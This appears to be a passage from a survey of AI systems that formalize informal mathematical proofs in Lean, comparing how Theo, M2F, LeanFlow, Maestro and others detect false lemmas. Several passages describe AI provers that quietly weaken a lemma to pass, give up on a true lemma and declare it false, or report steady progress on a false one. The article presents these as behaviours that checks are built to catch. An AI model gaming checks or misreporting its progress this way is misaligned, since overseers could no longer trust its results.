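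Next, Theo writes the formal statement of the theorem and compares it with the text, partly by translating the Lean back into English. Another agent reviews each reported difference, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the statement. If the statement needs a concept that is missing or wrongly defined, Theo goes back to the definitions. This comparison catches swapped quantifiers and added assumptions, but it doesn't catch a false theorem that was translated faithfully.

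Theo's critic questions the informal proof without seeing any Lean. According to Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, it looks for problems such as terms used before they are defined and hidden case distinctions. Theo limits the number of rounds, so a proof can move on with questions still open. The critic can also miss a false step, as other AI reviewers do.

Theo then splits the proof into lemmas and proves the main result before the lemmas, using their unproved statements as premises. This order shows whether each lemma is usable. If a lemma established only that √2 + √3 is not a whole number, the proof of irrationality would fail before anyone had spent time proving the lemma. But the false lemma about irrational sums passes this test because it implies more than the theorem needs.

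When a proof attempt fails, the prover's diagnosis determines where Theo sends the work:

- If a fact is missing, Theo redoes the split into lemmas.
- If a lemma is too weak or contradicts something, Theo rewrites its formal statement.
- If a lemma that looked simple keeps failing, Theo gives it its own informal proof and splits it further.

A separate program accepts a proof only if the statement is unchanged, character for character, so a stuck prover can't quietly weaken the lemma.

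### What Theo has done

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested Theo on 32 random problems from PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems stated in Lean. Theo had no internet access and wrote its own informal proofs. It proved all 32, which implies with 95% confidence that it would solve at least about 91% of the full set. The runs used about $150 of a subscription, or $5 per problem, and would have cost about $29 per problem at pay-per-call prices.

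This test covers only half of what Theo does. PutnamBench supplies the formal statements, so success on it is only weak evidence of how well Theo writes definitions or checks that a statement is faithful. The benchmark is also nearly solved, since another system, Maestro, had proved 669 of the 672 problems by October 2026.

The seven research papers are a better test of the whole design. Theo formalized their main theorems, and human experts checked the statements. The subscriptions cost about $1,200 over six months. At pay-per-call prices, formalizing each paper would have cost between $438 and $4,527.

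Theo found problems in two of the papers. One is about the median mechanism, a way to choose the location of a shared facility. Two guarantees in that paper assume that a mechanism can add cn copies of a predicted location, where n is the number of people and c is a constant. The mechanism has to round cn down to a whole number, which makes the guarantees slightly too strong for some values of n. Theo added the assumption that cn is whole.

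The more serious problem was the false Lemma 2.6 in Pham's paper, published at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The lemma's proof shrinks what the paper calls a minimum tower and assumes that the smaller tower still satisfies the same condition. That requires one set to lie inside another, which the paper never states and which isn't always true. The paper uses Lemma 2.6 to show that a certain map reaches every element of its target, and then uses the map to count. Without the lemma, neither the count nor the bound in Lemma 2.9 is justified.

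Theo's counterexample, a family of one triple and ten single-element sets, also had to meet the theorem's condition that the family has no cover of low total weight. A cover is a collection of sets such that every member of the family contains at least one of them, and a set with k elements has weight pᵏ. Any cover of Theo's family must include either the empty set, which has weight 1, or all ten single-element sets, which have total weight 10/16 = 0.625 when p = 1/16. Both are above the paper's threshold of 1/2, so the family meets the condition, and the lemma fails for it.

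Soltani Moakhar and colleagues say that checking every step against the paper's literal definitions exposed the gap. A computer science expert worked with Theo on this paper, so the system had some help finding it.

### Settling the statements first

Theo writes some statements while it is proving others. M2F (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for textbooks and long papers, separates the two jobs completely. It first writes every statement in the source with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and repairs the code until the whole project compiles. Then it freezes the statements and fills in the proofs. It keeps an edit only if Lean reports fewer errors than before, or the same number of errors and fewer missing proofs.

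In about three weeks, M2F turned 479 pages of analysis textbooks and research papers into 153,853 lines of Lean. Between the two stages, a human expert compared the theorem statements with the source. Wang and colleagues did not trust AI reviewers to do this, because a reviewer may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statement. On a separate benchmark of 100 algebra problems, M2F failed on four, one of which had a faulty formal statement that nobody could prove. GPT-5.2 Pro and other models had missed the fault, but an expert found it by following the record of M2F's failed attempts.

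When a proof fails, M2F plans a new proof of the same statement and never revisits the statement itself. Its standard settings allow 10 tries for each of 21 plans, so a false lemma could use up 210 attempts.

LeanFlow uses an AI reviewer where M2F uses the human expert. The reviewer works in a fresh context and compares each formal statement with the source, including its quantifiers, assumptions and conclusion. If anything fails, the work goes back to the skeleton, and no proving starts until the reviewer approves. In an example from Milikić and colleagues, the source was a paper that describes all Pythagorean triples with a single set of polynomials. A draft written without review compiled even though it replaced the polynomials with functions that merely take the right values at whole numbers. The reviewed version kept the polynomials.

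LeanFlow's prover may not change a statement after it has been approved. Milikić and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a proof impossible if the source has a typo or leaves out a condition. The reviewer's job is to confirm that the Lean matches the source, so a false lemma that has been faithfully translated gets approved and locked.

Turing Agent reviews the main theorem in a similar way but reviews a lemma only when the proving agent requests it, usually because a concept is new or the order of the quantifiers is unclear. Reviewing every lemma would take too many model calls. Like Theo, it requires Lean to confirm that the lemmas imply the goal before work on them begins. If a review finds a fault, the agent revises the statement or its definitions. If a proof fails, the agent revises the proof or splits the lemma further. Chen and colleagues' reviews can therefore catch misread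 lemmas, but splitting a false lemma only creates more work, because at least one of the new lemmas must also be false.

### One step at a time

The tutoring system LeanTutor translates a student's proof into Lean one step at a time and compiles the proof so far after each step. If Lean reports only that some goals remain unproved, LeanTutor treats the step as correct and continues. If Lean reports any other error, LeanTutor stops, removes the faulty step, and searches for a next step that leads to a complete proof. It then gives the student a hint.

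For an AI-written draft, stopping at the first step that fails would keep the formalizer from translating twenty more steps that rest on a false one. But as *LeanTutor* acknowledges, a bad translation can make the system stop at a correct step. The system also follows the order of the text, so it reaches a false step on the last page only after working through the earlier pages.

### Looking for a counterexample first

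Proof assistants have tools that look for counterexamples, such as `nitpick` in Isabelle and `plausible` in Lean. They use techniques from software testing, such as trying random values. This works well for a claim about small whole numbers but not for the lemma about irrational sums, because a computer can't tell whether a number is irrational by calculating its digits.

A language model can instead find a counterexample by reasoning. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose a counterexample and then prove in Lean that it works. To get enough training problems, they took theorems with known proofs and removed an assumption from each, which often makes the theorem false. This gave them 575,000 candidate problems.

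The method also narrows the search for a counterexample, because any counterexample to the shortened theorem must violate the removed assumption. Otherwise, the original theorem would apply to it. For example, a rational number plus an irrational one is always irrational. If we drop the assumption that one of the numbers is rational, the claim becomes false, and every counterexample must consist of two irrational numbers. In training, the model gets partial credit for proving that its example violates the removed assumption.

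Another option is to let the prover choose between proving a lemma and proving its negation. The negation must cover the whole statement, assumptions included. For the lemma about irrational sums, it looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem sum_irrational_disproof :
    ¬ ∀ x y : ℝ, Irrational x → Irrational y →
        0 < x → 0 < y → Irrational (x + y) := by
  sorry
```

This means the rule fails for at least one pair of numbers. A careless prover might instead try to show that x + y is rational for every such pair, which is also false. To replace this `sorry`, the prover needs to show that √2 and 2 − √2 are positive and irrational, and that they sum to 2.

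A stuck prover may also give up on a true lemma and declare it false. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, guards against this in its prover's instructions. The prover may test small cases numerically, but it may switch to proving the negation only if it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous argument, not just because the lemma is hard to prove.

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a theorem into lemmas, tries to prove them in parallel, and then revises the whole plan around the failures. On 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems (43%), the prover disproved at least one of the lemmas that the system had proposed. This shows that false lemmas are common when a model plans a Lean proof, but it doesn't measure how often finished informal proofs by AI are wrong.

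In one case, the system proposed that any function on the whole numbers that never decreases and satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n) must be a power function such as n² or n³. The function that is always zero is a counterexample. The prover reported this and suggested assuming f(1) = 1, and the next plan included this assumption.

In another case, the informal idea was right but the formal lemma was false. Multiplying a number by two adds a zero to the end of its binary form, so 5 (101) becomes 10 (1010). But Lean's library lists the least significant binary digit first, so the zero belongs at the front of the list. Disproving a formal lemma therefore doesn't show that the draft is wrong, and somebody has to compare the two before deciding which to correct.

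The search for counterexamples also fails if a false lemma has only unusual ones, so finding none after an hour is weak evidence that a difficult lemma is true.

### The riskiest lemma first

AI drafts often gloss over their hardest step, so a formalizer can save work by starting with the lemma most likely to fail instead of following the order of the text.

Suppose a proof needs nine routine lemmas and one hard one. Each routine lemma takes 2 hours and has a 2% chance of being false. The hard lemma takes 10 hours and has a 40% chance of being false. Assume that finding out a lemma is false takes as long as proving it would, and that work stops at the first false one.

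Moving the hard lemma from last to first reduces the average work from 25 hours to 20. If only the hard lemma is false, the formalizer loses 10 hours with it first, instead of 28 with it last. Starting with a half-hour search for a counterexample to the hard lemma would lower the average to about 18.5 hours, if the search found one in half of the cases where the lemma is false.

The best order for checking lemmas is by the time each takes divided by its chance of being false, lowest first, as in Mitten's rule for ordering tests, so the hardest lemma doesn't always come first. If the hard lemma were a famous theorem with only a 1% chance of being misquoted, the routine lemmas should go before it.

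Nobody seems to have published a test of this policy, but *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a related check. One agent splits a difficult result into lemmas, and another judges the plan before any of it becomes Lean code. The judge rejects a plan if it relies on something false. It also rejects a plan in which one lemma is as hard as the original result and the others are routine, because that only moves the difficulty. If several plans all contain the same hard core, the judge reports that the problem probably lies higher up in the proof.

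The main weakness of working in order of risk is that someone has to estimate the risk. Theo estimates a lemma's complexity from the length of its formal statement, the nesting of its quantifiers and the wording of the source. It uses this estimate to decide whether to split the lemma, not which lemma to prove first. A short lemma with simple quantifiers can still be false, and the one about irrational sums would look low-risk.

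### When to stop trying

Limiting the effort spent on each lemma prevents a prover from working on a false one forever. Goedel-Architect limits the tokens and attempts for each lemma. When they run out, the prover must report whether the lemma seems false or just too hard, where it got stuck and what to change. The report goes to the agent that revises the plan.

In one run the prover stopped without proving a lemma about polynomials with five distinct whole-number roots. Its output described the lemma as true but in need of splitting into cases, and listed the cases. The next plan used that list, and the prover proved every case.

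Maestro sets no fixed limit on how long a prover can run. Li and colleagues argue that no single limit works, because a short one stops provers that have nearly finished and a long one delays everything else. Instead, provers send regular progress reports, and a coordinator decides whether to let them continue. The coordinator can also remove a whole branch of the proof while keeping the lemmas already proved. Relying on progress reports is risky because a prover can report steady progress on a false lemma.

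Both systems revise a plan for a Lean proof. When the plan comes from a written draft, a lemma still unproved at its limit should also go back to somebody who can read the draft. *PaperFormalizer* does something similar, returning to its review if Lean exposes an error. The best limit depends on how long the prover usually needs for similar true lemmas. If the limit is much shorter, most of the lemmas sent back will be true, and the reading will mostly waste effort.

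### Which techniques have been tested

A few of these techniques have been compared with an alternative while the rest of the system stayed nearly the same.

| Technique | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Making a new plan after failures (M2F) | One plan only | 100% of proofs completed in a sample from research papers, against 47% |
| Giving the prover one lemma at a time (LeanFlow) | Letting it choose | Kimi-K2.6 finished both papers, against neither; GPT-5.5 finished both either way |
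| Translating step by step (LeanTutor) | Translating the whole proof | 30% of wrong proofs handled correctly, against 22%; 18% of correct ones, against 27% |
| Starting from an informal proof (Goedel-Architect) | Starting from the formal statement | 9 of 9 hard problems solved, against none |

The LeanFlow result suggests that some of these controls matter less as models improve. The LeanTutor test used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and its margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show whether working step by step is better. The informal proofs in the last row came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a different model did the Lean work, so some of the gain may come from adding a second, stronger model.

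These tests measured how many proofs a system finished or translated correctly. That is related to how soon a system detects a false step, which none of them measured.

*Learning to Disprove* reports that its trained model has a success rate 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the best of the other models it was compared with. This shows that training improves the search for counterexamples, but not how much time the search saves in a formalization.

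Other comparisons cover whole systems. Maestro proved 34 of 48 recent research theorems with Claude Opus 5, while the same model in its ordinary coding agent proved 19. Chung and colleagues found that Goedel-Architect solved 76% of 200 Putnam problems, while a single agent with Lean tools and the same model solved 54.5%. Neither result shows how much of the gain came from disproving lemmas or reporting the cause of a failure.

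Turing Agent wrote faithful formal statements for 57% to 62% of a set of computer science theorems, depending on the model, while Claude Code did so for 29% to 41%. But with one of the two models, Claude Code completed more proofs (87%, against 83%). These results fit a design whose main strength is reviewing statements.

For the other techniques, we have only their designers' descriptions and a few examples. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues did not test Theo without its critic or definition tests, or with the lemmas proved before the main result. Milikić and colleagues gave all their LeanFlow variants the same reviewed skeleton, so the only evidence that the review helps is the example about Pythagorean triples. Chung and colleagues did not run Goedel-Architect without the option to prove a negation.

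### A combined pipeline

The following order is a synthesis of these designs. Nobody has built or tested it as a whole.

1. Compare the draft's theorem and definitions with the original problem. If they differ, return the draft to its author.
2. Write any missing definitions in Lean and test them on known facts. Then write the formal statement, have a fresh reviewer compare it with the problem, and freeze it. If the review fails, correct the statement or the definitions.
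3. Have a critic question the informal proof, and send the questions to the author. The break-even rule helps decide how thorough this review should be.
4. Write the skeleton, and have Lean prove the theorem from the unproved lemmas. If that fails, revise the split into lemmas.
5. Search for counterexamples to each lemma, and let the prover attempt the negation. If it succeeds, compare the formal lemma with the draft. Correct the Lean if the translation is wrong, and return the draft to its author if the lemma itself is wrong.
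6. Prove the remaining lemmas in order of risk. When a lemma reaches its limit, send it back to step 3 with a report of where the prover got stuck.
7. Run `#print axioms`, and compare the finished code with the written proof. Correct the written proof wherever the code takes a different route.

Only the main theorem stays frozen. The lemmas have to remain open to correction, because otherwise a false one would block the work, as can happen in LeanFlow. A prover that finds a problem with a lemma has to report it instead of changing the lemma on its own, so that the author can change the draft too.

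The last step, checking that the formal proof is faithful to the written one, still depends on judgment. Jana and colleagues found no reliable check for it, so they left it out of the automatic scoring they use to train AIProver.

### The false lemma in the pipeline

The draft that derives the irrationality of √2 + √3 from the false lemma about irrational sums passes step 1, because its theorem matches the problem. Mathlib already defines everything in the draft, so step 2 only requires confirming that `Irrational (Real.sqrt 2 + Real.sqrt 3)` is the right statement.

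The critic has the first chance to catch the error. The draft doesn't prove its lemma, so a competent critic should ask why the lemma is true. The author might then notice that √2 and 2 − √2 add up to 2. But suppose the critic accepts the lemma as a standard fact.

Step 4 doesn't catch the error either, because the theorem does follow from the lemma. A reviewer who compared the lemma's formal statement with the draft would also approve it, because the translation is accurate.

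The false lemma should fail at step 5. To disprove it, an agent needs two positive irrational numbers with a rational sum. It can choose the sum first, say 2, and subtract an irrational number between 0 and 2. Subtracting √2 gives 2 − √2, and the prover can then use √2 and 2 − √2 to complete `sum_irrational_disproof`. The formal lemma matches the draft, so the error is in the draft. The draft goes back to its author with the counterexample before anyone has tried to prove the lemma.

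If the search missed this, the prover would get stuck in step 6, because assuming that the sum is a rational number q shows only that q − x is irrational. A reader who saw that in the prover's report could build a counterexample from any suitable q and x.

The author can repair the draft with the squaring argument. The new skeleton needs a lemma that √6 is irrational, which is true, so the search for a counterexample finds nothing. The formal statement from step 2 does not change, so the only Lean code lost is the false lemma and the few lines that applied it.
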